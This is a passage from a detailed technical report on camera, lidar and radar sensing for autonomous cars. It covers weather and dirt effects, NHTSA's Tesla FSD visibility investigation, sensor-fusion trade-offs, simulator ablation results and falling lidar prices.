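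Lidar loses that advantage when the dust is thick enough. If the storm had been as dense as the worst fog in the table, a lidar with the same clear-air range would have lost sight of a pale wall at 36 metres, and of a pedestrian in dark clothes at a shorter distance. The Phoenix recording shows that lidar can beat cameras in a dust storm, but without the density of the dust and the pedestrian's distance, we can't tell how bad a storm must be before lidar fails too. Engineers who expect thick dust or smoke plan for that failure. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026), for example, proposes that a vehicle track its position by relying more on radar as its lidar becomes less reliable.

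### Rain, spray and snow

Rain degrades camera images mostly after it lands on the lens or the road. A drop on the lens acts as a second lens and blurs part of the picture. At night, a wet road also reflects headlights and shop signs, so lights appear in the image where there is only tarmac.

A wet road can disappear from a lidar's point cloud. Dry tarmac is rough and scatters some of each pulse back to the sensor, but a film of water reflects most of the pulse away from the car. Spray behind a truck can cause the opposite error, since it may appear as a dense cloud of points that looks solid. Braking for every such cloud would be dangerous on a wet motorway, but software that ignores them might miss a real obstacle hidden in the spray. Waymo says its newest lidar can see through heavy road spray, but gives no figures.

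Raindrops are about as large as the radar's wavelength, so heavy rain weakens the radar signal. A common estimate for rain falling at 25 millimetres an hour is a loss of about ten decibels per kilometre. A radar that can just detect a particular car at 150 metres in dry air would then detect it at about 130. This loss is small compared with lidar's loss in thick fog.

Snowflakes send false echoes back to the lidar, hide objects behind them, and weaken the pulses that get past, according to *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026). An earlier analysis by Sun and colleagues found that lidar detected up to 50% fewer vehicles in heavy snow. But it combined recordings from several projects that had used different lidars, so differences between the sensors may explain part of the drop. Simulations avoid that problem, and in them detection usually gets steadily worse as more snow falls. Most of them, however,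 model only falling snow and leave out the snow lying on cars and roads, which changes the shapes that the software has learned to recognise.

The damage to a sensor's data is also a poor predictor of how much the driving suffers. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) collected 72 ways of disturbing sensor data, 41 for cameras and 31 for lidar, including artificial rain, fog, snow and glare. They first applied these to recordings, then fed disturbed data to the software of a Volkswagen Passat while the car drove along a public street with a speed limit of 30 kilometres per hour.

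Some camera disturbances caused only small average errors on the recordings but made the real car steer erratically, leave its lane or hit something. With lidar, the software lost some objects but placed the rest fairly accurately, and the number of objects it lost was a poor predictor of whether the car would fail.

The experiment doesn't show that lidar is the steadier sensor, because the difference in behaviour could come from the software as easily as from the sensors. The camera system was a small neural network that turned images directly into steering commands, while the lidar system grouped points into objects and planned a path around them. Lambertenghi and colleagues also found that training the camera network on disturbed images made it more reliable in rain and glare, so at least some of its failures came from unfamiliar images rather than missing information.

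### Dark, shiny and distant objects

Dark surfaces can be hard for lidar to detect even in clear weather. A black car may reflect 5% of the light that hits it, and a white van 80%. Because the echo weakens with the square of the distance, a lidar that can detect the van at 200 metres can detect the black car only within 50 metres. A black car may also be hard to detect with a camera at night, but it is easy to detect by day against a pale road.

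A mirror-like surface, such as a clean window or a polished metal panel, reflects a lidar pulse away at an angle. The lidar then gets either no echo or an echo from whatever the pulse hits next. In the second case, it records a nonexistent object behind the surface. Camera software can also mistake reflections in glass buildings for real objects, although it can often identify a reflection from its frame and surroundings.

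Road signs cause the opposite problem. Their coating sends light straight back to its source so that drivers can read them in the headlights. The strong echo can overload a lidar's detector and spill into neighbouring measurements, surrounding the sign with false points that could hide a pedestrian standing beside it. Waymo says it redesigned how its newest lidar illuminates a scene and processes the data, partly to avoid this distortion.

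The gaps between points also grow with distance. With the same spacing of 0.2 degrees, a pedestrian 1.8 metres tall and half a metre wide returns about 30 points at 50 metres, seven at 100 and two at 200. The distance to each point remains accurate, but two points are little evidence for deciding whether to brake. A camera with pixels ten times closer together would have nearly 200 pixels on the pedestrian at 200 metres, though it couldn't locate the pedestrian precisely.

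### Dirt on the sensor

Small splashes of mud impair cameras more than lidars. A wide-angle car camera may have an opening of only 2.4 millimetres, so a three-millimetre splash directly in front of it can block the view. The same splash blocks less than 2% of the light entering a lidar with a 25-millimetre receiving lens.

An even film of salt or dust weakens a lidar's signal more than a camera's, because the lidar's light passes through it twice. If the film lets 70% of the light through, the camera keeps 70% of its signal and the lidar keeps 49%. But the film also scatters sunlight into the camera, so a slightly dirty lens that works well at noon can fail when the sun is low.

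Radar waves pass through a plastic bumper and most thin, dry dirt, but wet snow or thick mud absorbs them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites a study of how sediment on a radar weakens its signal. Radar, like every other sensor, therefore needs a way to clean itself or detect that it is dirty.

### Crashes in reduced visibility

On October 17, 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four crashes in reduced visibility. The inquiry covers the supervised system, not the robotaxis. On March 18, 2026, the agency moved the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the number of vehicles under investigation had grown from 2.4 million to 3.2 million.

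NHTSA's main concern is whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software can detect when its cameras have poor visibility. Tesla introduced a system for this in 2021, when it began removing radar. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

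Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. It also told NHTSA that limits in its data kept it from consistently identifying all such crashes, so the agency thinks there may be more. When NHTSA opened the second stage of its investigation, it added six recent incidents to examine.

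The latest official document is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated July 2, 2026. The agency asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and whether the photon-counting method would have helped in each crash. It also asked why Tesla had changed a warning of degraded performance from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Finally, it requested everything related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document whose contents are not public. NHTSA considered this material relevant to Tesla's understanding of what a camera-only system can't do.

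NHTSA also listed public statements by Tesla and Musk and asked whether they were accurate. One was Musk's reply that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", posted under a video about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla had until August 12 to answer. In October, IT之家 reported that the investigation was still under way.

The nine crashes show that the problem is real but not how common it is, because NHTSA hasn't compared their number with the miles FSD drove in poor visibility or with how often human drivers crash in the same conditions. The crashes also support radar at least as strongly as lidar. Radar could have measured the distance and speed of a vehicle ahead in glare, fog or dust, while lidar would have worked in glare but might have failed to detect the vehicle in thick fog.

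### When is slowing down enough?

Supporters of cameras can reply that a car that can't see should slow down or stop, as a careful person would. A car is safe from stationary obstacles if it can stop within the distance it can see. The table gives the highest speed that allows this, assuming the car starts to brake after half a second and slows at 7 m/s² on a dry road or 4 m/s² on a wet one.

| Distance the car can see | Dry road | Wet road |
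|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 20 mph | 16 mph |
| 25 m | 35 mph | 27 mph |
| 50 m | 52 mph | 40 mph |
| 100 m | 76 mph | 59 mph |

In a city, a camera-only robotaxi can often cope with fog. Even with a view of only 25 metres, it could keep going at ordinary urban speeds on a dry street. If the fog gets thicker, it can pull over, which delays the passenger. Tesla already plans for its robotaxis to park in extreme weather. Cars with lidar need the same fallback, since lidar also loses most of its range in dense fog.

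Slowing down or stopping when the cameras can't see works less well on a highway. A car that enters a wall of dust at 65 miles per hour needs about 75 metres to stop. If it can suddenly see only 25 metres, it will hit a stationary car at nearly 60 miles per hour. It has to slow down before it reaches the dust, which is possible if the cameras can see the wall approaching. Slowing down in time is harder when the glare comes from the sun appearing over the crest of a hill. Stopping can also be dangerous, because the driver behind may not see the stopped car. A sensor that still works gives the car time to find an exit or a wide shoulder.

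Slowing down also works only if the car can detect that it can't see, an ability NHTSA found lacking in the crashes it reviewed. A supervised system must detect this early enough to warn a human, who needs time to look up, understand the situation and brake. At 65 miles per hour, a warning two seconds before impact leaves 58 metres to do all three.

At night, a grey kitten on grey tarmac is a harder case for a camera than fog. The camera can still see the road, the kerbs and the parked cars, so the software has no obvious sign that it is missing anything. The car would have to drive slowly on every dark street in case an animal was there. Tesla can avoid that by closing its robotaxi service at 11 p.m., but a company that wants to run all night needs cameras or another sensor that can detect the kitten.

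## Does a second kind of sensor help the car or confuse it?

A second kind of sensor can detect what the cameras miss, but its readings sometimes contradict theirs. In August 2025, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that combining cameras, radar and lidar was probably the right way to reach superhuman safety, according to Teslarati. Musk replied on X that "lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention". If they disagree with the cameras, he asked, "which one wins?" He added that this ambiguity was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways, and that Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to make them safer.

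Musk was wrong about highways. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025) pointed out that Waymo had been testing driverless cars on freeways with its employees for years. In November 2025, Waymo opened freeway rides to selected customers, in cars with 40 sensors of three kinds, according to *Waymo is proving Elon Musk wrong* (2025). But Musk's general point has more support, because Tesla did have trouble combining radar with cameras.

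### Tesla's trouble with radar

The radars in Tesla's older cars measured distance and closing speed well but height badly. An antenna two centimetres tall produces a beam that spreads about 11 degrees from top to bottom. A bridge five metres above the radar and 100 metres ahead is three degrees above the horizontal, so its echo arrives in the same beam as the echo from a stopped truck on the road below. The Doppler shift can't separate them either, because the car approaches both at the same speed.

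In a June 2021 talk, Karpathy gave overpasses and manhole covers as examples of things that cause false radar readings (Yoney, 2021, *Watch Tesla Vision Development Explained By Company's AI Guru*). Software that acts on such readings brakes for bridges. Ignoring every stationary echo prevents this, but the software then also ignores stopped trucks. The car can use its cameras to decide which echoes to act on, and Musk took this as a reason to drop radar altogether, writing that since vision was more precise, it was "better to double down on vision than do sensor fusion".

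That conclusion doesn't quite follow. A camera that can identify a bridge on a clear day may still fail to detect a truck in fog, where the radar reading would be the only warning. Musk made a narrower claim in private. In May 2021 he told Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise". He also said that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but that no such radar existed. Lambert sent him examples and got no reply. Electrek also says that Tesla engineers reportedly tried to talk him out of removing the radar.

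Tesla began shipping cars without it that month. Automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning didn't work in the new cars at first, though Yoney expected Tesla to restore them within weeks. Tesla also lowered the speeds at which Autopilot would work and still hadn't returned to the old limits a year later, according to Templeton's *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors*. He added that many owners complained of more "phantom braking", in which the car brakes, sometimes hard, for an obstacle that isn't there. In February 2022, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months, NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in about 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years.

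If radar had been the main cause of phantom braking, removing it should have made the problem rarer. The complaints show that phantom braking continued, but not whether it became more common. Tesla was selling more cars each month, news coverage encouraged owners to report problems, and some 2021 cars still had radar. Tesla also changed its vision software when it removed the radar, so the episode isn't a clean test for either side.

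### Which sensor wins?

Levinson of Zoox accepts that every sensor adds noise. But he told Templeton that contradictory data need not be a drawback, because with good fusion the software can still extract the true signal. Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur quoted by Electrek, made a similar point about Musk's question. He wrote that fusion produces a better estimate than any of the sensors could give alone, rather than selecting one sensor over the others.

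A small example shows how. Suppose a lidar reports something solid in the lane and the camera software reports a clear road. At any given moment, the chance of a real obstacle there is one in 1,000. In clear daylight:

- The lidar detects 99% of real obstacles and reports a false one in 0.1% of the moments when the lane is clear.
- The camera software detects 95% of real obstacles and reports a false one in 1% of the moments when the lane is clear.

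Out of a million moments, 1,000 have a real obstacle. The lidar detects it and the camera misses it in 1,000 × 0.99 × 0.05, or about 50 of them. Of the other 999,000, the lidar gives a false alarm while the camera correctly reports nothing in 999,000 × 0.001 × 0.99, or about 990. So when only the lidar reports an obstacle, the chance that it is real is 50 in 1,040, or about 5%.

Whether a second kind of sensor helps the car depends on the conditions. The table is based on the assumptions that the camera misses 60% of obstacles on an unlit road and that spray from a truck raises the lidar's false alarm rate to 5%.

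| Conditions | Lidar right, camera wrong | Lidar wrong, camera right | Chance of a real obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 50 | 990 | 5% |
| Unlit road | 590 | 990 | 37% |
| Spray by day | 50 | 49,500 | 0.1% |

If hitting an obstacle is 100 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the chance of a real obstacle is above about 1%. So it should brake on the unlit road, and also on the clear day, even though the camera is probably right there. It should keep going through the spray. It can also brake gently and wait a tenth of a second for the next readings.

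Always trusting the same sensor would give the wrong answer in at least one of these cases. But to choose correctly, the software needs an accurate estimate of how reliable each sensor is at that moment. If it doesn't detect the spray, it will use the clear-day figures and brake unnecessarily. So the problem Musk describes is a real risk when those estimates are wrong.

Developers can't assign each sensor a single reliability figure, either. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) sorted 400,000 objects from three standard data sets by whether camera detectors, lidar detectors or both had found them. Camera detectors found 16.8% of traffic cones that lidar detectors missed, but only 2.9% of trucks. These camera-only detections were most common between 10 and 30 metres, where designers usually trust lidar more, while lidar had a larger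 advantage behind the car than in front. When the team gave four existing fusion detectors a map of these patterns, their mAP (the detection score used earlier) rose by up to 1.3 points.

### Early and late fusion

Engineers can combine the sensors at several stages. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges the resulting lists of objects. The example above is late fusion, since each detector had already produced a result on whether there was an obstacle. In early fusion, the software combines the raw data, for instance by attaching the colour of the matching pixel to each lidar point, and runs a single detector on the result. Many recent systems combine the data at a middle stage. Separate networks first turn the image and the point cloud into grids of features, often in bird's-eye view, and another network processes both grids together.

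Early and middle fusion can use evidence that is too weak for either sensor alone. A pedestrian 200 metres away may return only two lidar points and appear on camera as a faint upright shape. A lidar detector would discard the points as noise and a camera detector would discard the shape, so late fusion would have nothing to combine. A network that receives both kinds of data can learn that two points in the same place as an upright shape usually mean a person.

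The disadvantage is that the data have to match exactly. If the camera takes its picture 50 milliseconds after the lidar measures the same spot, a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 1.5 metres in between. Unless the software corrects for this, it may attach a pedestrian's colours to the wall behind. Late fusion tolerates such errors better, and if one sensor fails, the other detector keeps working.

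Some detectors are designed to keep both advantages. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes one with a camera branch, a lidar branch and a combined branch. The detector estimates how reliable each sensor is in the current scene, then uses the most suitable branch for each object. This is close to what the worked example requires.

### How much safer are two sensors than one?

Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss one object in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same object with probability

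(1/10,000) × (1/10,000) = 1 in 100 million

Few real systems come close to this, because some events make both channels fail. Thick fog affects both sensors, mud from a truck can cover both, and a power fault can switch both off. Both detectors may also have trained on recordings that contained no overturned trucks. Reliability engineers call these common-cause failures. If *p* is the chance that one channel misses an object and *β* is the share of its misses that have a common cause, the chance that both miss it is about

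*βp* + (1 − *β*)²*p*²

If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *β* is 1%, the first term is one in a million and the second is about one in 100 million. A common cause behind 1% of failures therefore makes the pair fail about 100 times as often as it would if the channels failed independently, though still 100 times less often than one channel. If the share is 10%, the pair is only ten times better than one channel. Making each channel ten times more reliable would improve the pair only about tenfold if the share of common causes stayed the same, compared with a hundredfold for an independent pair.

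Two channels also produce more false alarms if either one can make the car brake. Suppose that each channel also gives one false alarm every 10,000 miles, and that all errors are independent:

| Rule for braking | Missed objects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1 in 10,000 | every 10,000 miles |
| Either channel detects something | 1 in 100 million | every 5,000 miles |
| Both channels detect something | 1 in 5,000 | almost never |

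Musk's complaint about radar applies to the second rule, under which any false echo from a bridge can stop the car. Tesla's 2016 system used the third rule, and a car running it drove under a trailer at Williston. Weighing the evidence, as in the worked example, usually works better than either rule because a strong detection by one sensor can outweigh the other's failure to detect anything, while a weak detection doesn't have to.

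These figures apply only to jobs that either sensor can do alone. Dolgov stresses the other jobs, and said that the sensors are complementary, "not backups to each other," according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. But Waymo also describes some cases in which one sensor covers for another. Mathews (2025) reported in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* that Thirumalai, at a conference in August 2025, called lidar and radar "an additional safety net" and showed videos in which the lidar detected people about to enter the road when the cameras did not.

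### Mobileye's two systems

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance systems to many carmakers, designed its self-driving system on the principle that two systems that fail independently will rarely fail at the same time. It built one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Each produces its own model of the surroundings, and the car then combines the two models. In 2020 the company released a video of a test car driving through Jerusalem on the camera system alone.

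Keeping the systems separate stops developers from using lidar to hide weak vision, which was Karpathy's worry. It could also make testing much easier. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than one object in *N*, a test needs about 3*N* objects without a miss. Showing a rate of one in 100 million directly would take 300 million objects. A company could instead test each system on 30,000 objects, enough to show a rate of one in 10,000, and multiply the two rates.

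The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and testing the systems separately can't show that they are. To rule out common-cause failures at a rate of one in a million, Mobileye would have to run both systems together on three million objects and find none that both had missed. That is 100 times as many objects as for each separate test, and a hundredth of the 300 million needed to prove the full claim.

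Because each system in this design makes its own detections, the car can also miss a distant pedestrian who appears only as two lidar points and a faint outline on camera. Combining the lidar and camera data would have been enough to detect the pedestrian. And the second system can't duplicate everything the first one does, because neither radar nor lidar can tell a red light from a green one.

### Why extra information can hurt a trained network

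An ideal decision-maker never loses by receiving more information. Suppose a driver must choose an action *a*, and *U*(*a*) is how well it turns out. If an extra sensor gives a reading *r* before the choice, then

E[ max E[*U*(*a*) | *r*] ] ≥ max E[*U*(*a*)]

where E means the average and each maximum is over the possible actions. The left side is the average result of choosing the best action for each reading. The right side is the result of choosing one action for all readings. The left side can't be smaller, because the driver could always ignore the reading and choose that one action anyway.

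Adding a second input can make a neural network less accurate, even though the network could match one with a single input by giving the second no weight. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, found that training often fails to reach that solution. They trained networks to recognise 400 kinds of human action in short videos. A network that used only the images was right 72.6% of the time. Adding the soundtrack lowered this to 71.4%, and adding both the soundtrack and a record of how each pixel moved lowered it to 70.0%.

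The larger networks did better on the training videos and worse on new ones, so they had memorised details that didn't generalise. The part that processed sound started memorising sooner than the part that processed images, but ordinary training treated both alike. Wang and colleagues then gave each input its own training signal and put more weight on inputs from which the network was still learning something general. With that change, the network with sound reached 75.8%, three points more than the network with images alone, so the sound was useful but ordinary training had failed to exploit it.

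*Modality Competition* (2022) proves that when a simplified network is trained on two inputs together in the ordinary way, there is a substantial chance that the part handling one of them learns poor features. Once the network can fit most of the training examples using the stronger input, it learns little from the weaker one.

Lidar is usually the stronger input in cars. A network learns to find objects in point clouds faster than in images. *Efficient Multimodal 3D Object Detector via Instance-Level Contrastive Distillation* (2025) reports that detectors combining the two therefore rely too much on lidar early in training and sometimes perform worse than lidar-only detectors. *Fusion4CA* cites the same imbalance as the reason many fusion detectors gain little from their cameras.

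This imbalance can also destroy redundancy. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) removed all the lidar points from several popular fusion detectors while their cameras kept working. The detectors found nothing, just like a lidar-only detector. A car that relied on such software couldn't detect objects if its lidar failed, even with working cameras. *BEVFusion* (2022) largely avoided this by processing camera images in a separate stream that doesn't need lidar points, and it held up much better than a lidar-only detector when part of the lidar data was missing.

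Those detectors failed because they had barely learned to use their cameras, not because the two sensors disagreed, so none of this is quite the contention Musk described. The remedy is better training and a design that keeps the data streams separate.

### False correlations

Extra information can also mislead a network that learns to drive by imitating people. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians. If it can see the light, it learns instead to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded driving almost perfectly. On the road, it then never starts braking, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

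They tested the idea by giving networks the previous action as an extra input in several simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, the network with this extra information predicted the expert's recorded moves better but played worse. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared networks with and without the car's recent path as an extra input.

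| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded driving | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Human interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied a great deal between runs, but the pattern fits the theory. The network with more information did better on recordings but drove worse. The harmful input was a record of the car's own behaviour, which is an unusually good predictor of what the car does next. A lidar reading of the road ahead contains fewer such clues, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the theory than against lidar.

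*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) reports a result closer to Musk's concern. The team tested seven driving models in CARLA, a driving simulator, on pairs of routes that were identical except for one unfamiliar element. Their combined score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both safe progress and the share of routes completed without a violation. TransFuser++, the only model with lidar, scored 33 on routes with a standard construction site and zero when the team removed the large warning sign. SimLingo, a camera-only model, fell from 76 to 56. The paper concludes that TransFuser++ had learned to recognize the particular lidar pattern of the simulator's construction sites rather than to avoid solid objects.

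The lidar didn't help with a wall across the road, either. Four of the five walls had a full-size picture of a road on them, which can fool a camera but not a distance measurement. The scores of all the leading models fell from nearly 100 to zero, including that of TransFuser++, even though its lidar measured the wall.

Even so, TransFuser++ did best of the learned models on the unfamiliar routes overall:

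| Model | Input | Familiar routes | Unfamiliar routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | cameras and lidar | 80.8 | 67.5 |
| PlanT 2.0 | exact positions from the simulator | 86.4 | 64.8 |
| SimLingo | one camera | 80.9 | 62.2 |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 |

These models differ in much more than their sensors, so the lead may not come from the lidar. PlanT 2.0 is more informative. It received the exact position of every object and still lost a quarter of its score, because it had learned to react to familiar arrangements of objects. Better measurements don't help a network that hasn't learned how to use them. A separate rule that brakes for anything solid in the lane would have stopped the car before the wall, which is one reason to keep such a rule outside the network.

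### Driving tests with and without lidar

In an ablation, researchers remove one component from a system, retrain the system and measure the change. This is better evidence than a comparison of different models because everything else stays the same. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports an ablation of TransFuser v6, a later version of the same model, trained in CARLA with four combinations of sensors.

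The tests used two benchmarks. Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one difficult situation, such as a car cutting in. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about two kilometres. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and violations. Each figure below is an average over three separately trained copies of the model.

| Sensors | Bench2Drive score | Bench2Drive routes without a violation | Longest6 score |
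|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 91.6 | 79.5% | 43 |
| Cameras and lidar | 94.7 | 85.6% | 52 |
| Cameras and radar | 94.2 | 85.3% | 52 |
| Cameras, lidar and radar | 95.0 | 84.3% | 54 |
| Rule-based driver with exact positions | 96.8 | 96.6% | 73 |

Adding lidar cut the share of failed Bench2Drive routes from 20.5% to 14.4%. If contention between the sensors had outweighed the benefit of the extra data, the scores would have fallen. But radar helped almost as much as lidar. Once the model had one of them, adding the other made little difference, since the remaining gaps are about as large as the variation between copies of the model. The result supports adding a second kind of sensor but doesn't show that it has to be lidar.

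Better training raised scores more than adding a sensor did. The previous version of TransFuser, which had lidar, scored 83.5 on Bench2Drive, eight points less than the new version with cameras alone. As Tesla would expect, software improvements can outweigh a sensor at this level of performance, but adding lidar to the new version still gained three points.

Lidar makes almost no difference on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from real recordings. A planner receives the sensor data from one moment and plans the next four seconds, and a simple simulation scores the plan for collisions, progress and comfort. *SUV* (2026) reports a score of 84.0 for TransFuser, which uses cameras and lidar. Nguyen and colleagues report 83.8 for a version that replaces the lidar data with fixed position codes.

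NAVSIM scarcely tests whether a planner can see the traffic, so its results don't show that cars can do without lidar. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced the camera images in a leading planner called DrivoR with stored data from earlier drives through the same place. Those data show the road but not the cars and people now on it.

| Planner | Information about the scene | NAVSIM score |
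|---|---|---|
| Human driver | everything the driver saw | 94.8 |
| DrivoR | current camera images | 93.7 |
| DrivoR with memory | earlier drives only | 91.1 |
| SUV | one front camera | 90.8 |
| PLUTO | exact positions of everything | 87.9 |
| TransFuser | cameras and lidar | 84.0 |
| DrivoR without cameras or memory | none | 72.9 |

A planner that couldn't see the current traffic beat one with cameras and lidar, and also beat PLUTO, whose score comes from *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026). This was partly because NAVSIM gives every planner the car's speed and whether it is braking. If the recorded driver had already begun to brake for a red light, the planner could keep braking without seeing the light. It also drove cautiously where traffic was usually dense, and the four-second test left little time for a collision.

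Bench2Drive is harder than NAVSIM to pass with memory instead of cameras, because each route starts with the car standing still and the car has to keep responding for longer. Löwens and colleagues found that DrivoR's Bench2Drive score fell from 61.0 with cameras to 34.7 with memory. So Bench2Drive does test perception, and its lidar ablation is stronger evidence than NAVSIM's.

But Bench2Drive is a small and easy test by the standards of driverless operation. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that models train in the same simulated towns where they are tested. On 12-kilometre routes through a town kept out of training, TransFuser v6 scored 4 out of 100 with all three kinds of sensor. A rule-based driver with exact positions scored 58.5.

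The 220 Bench2Drive routes total about 33 kilometres. That is enough to distinguish failing on 20% of hard situations from failing on 14%, but not one failure in 10,000 from one in a million, where Dolgov claims that cameras level off. The routes are also too short to give much weight to objects beyond 100 metres, where lidar has its largest advantage in measuring distance. Simulated sensors also don't reproduce most of the dirt, false echoes and glare that affect real ones, so the benchmark leaves out both lidar's best cases and some of the false readings behind Musk's complaint.

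### What Waymo says it found

Waymo could run a much better ablation, because it has recordings from more than 200 million driverless miles with cameras, lidar and radar. In August 2026 it told Axios that when it trained its models, visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. Thirumalai added that if the AI "just can't see it, the AI can't do much". In a Waymo post that week, he wrote that "the data is clear" on the need for more than cameras.

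Waymo published no figures with either statement. It didn't define visibility, say which sensors it had removed, or give separate results for day and night, city streets and freeways, or near and distant objects. It also didn't say whether the loss of visibility led to more collisions, and a car can lose sight of something for half a second without driving any differently. Waymo didn't separate radar from lidar either, so we can't tell from its statement whether cameras and radar would be enough.

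The most important missing detail is whether Waymo retrained its models after removing a sensor. If it only switched off the lidar in a network that had learned to depend on it, the cameras would appear to perform terribly, as they did in the detectors that found nothing without their lidar points. A network trained from the start on cameras alone would do better. Axios reports that Waymo made the finding while training its models, which may mean it retrained them. Even then, a fair test would have to give the camera-only model as much data, computing power and engineering effort as the full system.

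## What does lidar cost to buy, fit and keep working?

At Autonomy Day in 2019, Musk called lidar in cars expensive and unnecessary, and likened a car with many extra sensors to a person with "a whole bunch of expensive appendices", according to *Tesla touts lidar-free autonomy* (2019). Lidar was expensive then, but the price of an ordinary car lidar has since fallen to about $200. A robotaxi's full set of sensors still costs thousands of dollars.

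### From $75,000 to $200

Google's first self-driving cars used a rotating 64-laser lidar from Velodyne, a Californian company. Fortune (2017) reported that Waymo put the cost of a single top-of-the-range unit at more than $75,000 and claimed to have cut it by more than 90%, which would bring it below $7,500. Part of the saving came from making lidars in-house, which Waymo had done since December 2015, according to The Drive's *Google’s Self-Driving Car Arm Waymo Cuts Lidar Prices by 90 Percent*. Vision Systems Design's *Velodyne drops LIDAR cost with eye toward autonomous vehicle deployment* (2018) reported that Velodyne halved the price of its smaller 16-laser model to $4,000 in January 2018.

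The next drop came from two Chinese companies, Hesai and RoboSense, which sell lidars to carmakers by the hundred thousand.

| Period | Lidar | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2010s | Velodyne, 64 lasers | over $75,000 |
| 2017 | Velodyne, 16 lasers | $8,000 |
| 2018 | Velodyne, 16 lasers | $4,000 |
| Third quarter of 2023 | RoboSense, average for cars | about $460 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | RoboSense, average for cars | about $350 |
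| First half of 2025 | Hesai, average for all uses | about $310 |
| First half of 2026 | Hesai, average for all uses | about $206 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Hesai, average for all uses | about $200 |

The RoboSense prices come from Quartr's *Robosense Technology (2498) Q3 2024 earnings summary*. The Hesai averages are revenue divided by the number of lidars sold. Both figures for the half-years come from Hesai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). For the third quarter of 2026, 刘 (2026) reported lidar revenue of 978 million yuan on about 729,700 units in *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成 禾赛科技CFO樊鹏*. Dividing revenue by lidars sold in RoboSense's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives about 1,330 yuan ($196) per lidar, half the 2,700 yuan of a year earlier. These averages include lidars for robots and lawnmowers,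 and a little revenue from other products, so they are only a rough guide to what a carmaker pays.

The first and last rows also describe different products. The Velodyne unit measured all the way round the car, while a typical car lidar faces forward. If each forward-facing unit covers 120 degrees, a carmaker needs three for a full circle. Together they cost about $600, still less than a hundredth of the Velodyne unit's price.

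The price will probably not keep halving. Hesai's cost of sales in the first half of 2026 was about $125 per lidar and RoboSense's was about $160, so neither company could halve its price again without selling at a loss. RoboSense also reported that demand from AI companies had made components scarcer and more expensive. It lost about 160 million yuan in those six months, though much of its spending went on new products for robots. Hesai's lidar business made an operating profit of 145 million yuan in the third quarter, or about $30 a unit, which suggests that a company can sell lidars at $200 and still make a profit.

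### What the price buys

Most lidars on ordinary cars are long-range units, which detect hazards ahead on fast roads. Hesai's ATX, for example, weighs 500 grams and can detect objects up to 300 metres away. In late 2024 Hesai set the ATX's 2025 price at under $200, about half the price of the previous model, according to TechNode's *Chinese auto startup Hesai to supply 1.5 million lidar units* (2024). Hesai's chief executive, David Li, thought this price would make lidar attractive even for electric cars costing less than about $20,000 (interview in The Star, *China's Hesai to halve lidar prices next year*, 2024).

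Short-range lidars have a wide view and cover the areas beside and behind the car that a forward-facing unit misses. Hesai expects Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask a human to take over, to carry three to six lidars of both types, costing $500 to $1,000 per car, according to Bamboo Works' *Hesai hits 2025 profit target one quarter ahead of schedule*. That is about $167 per lidar.

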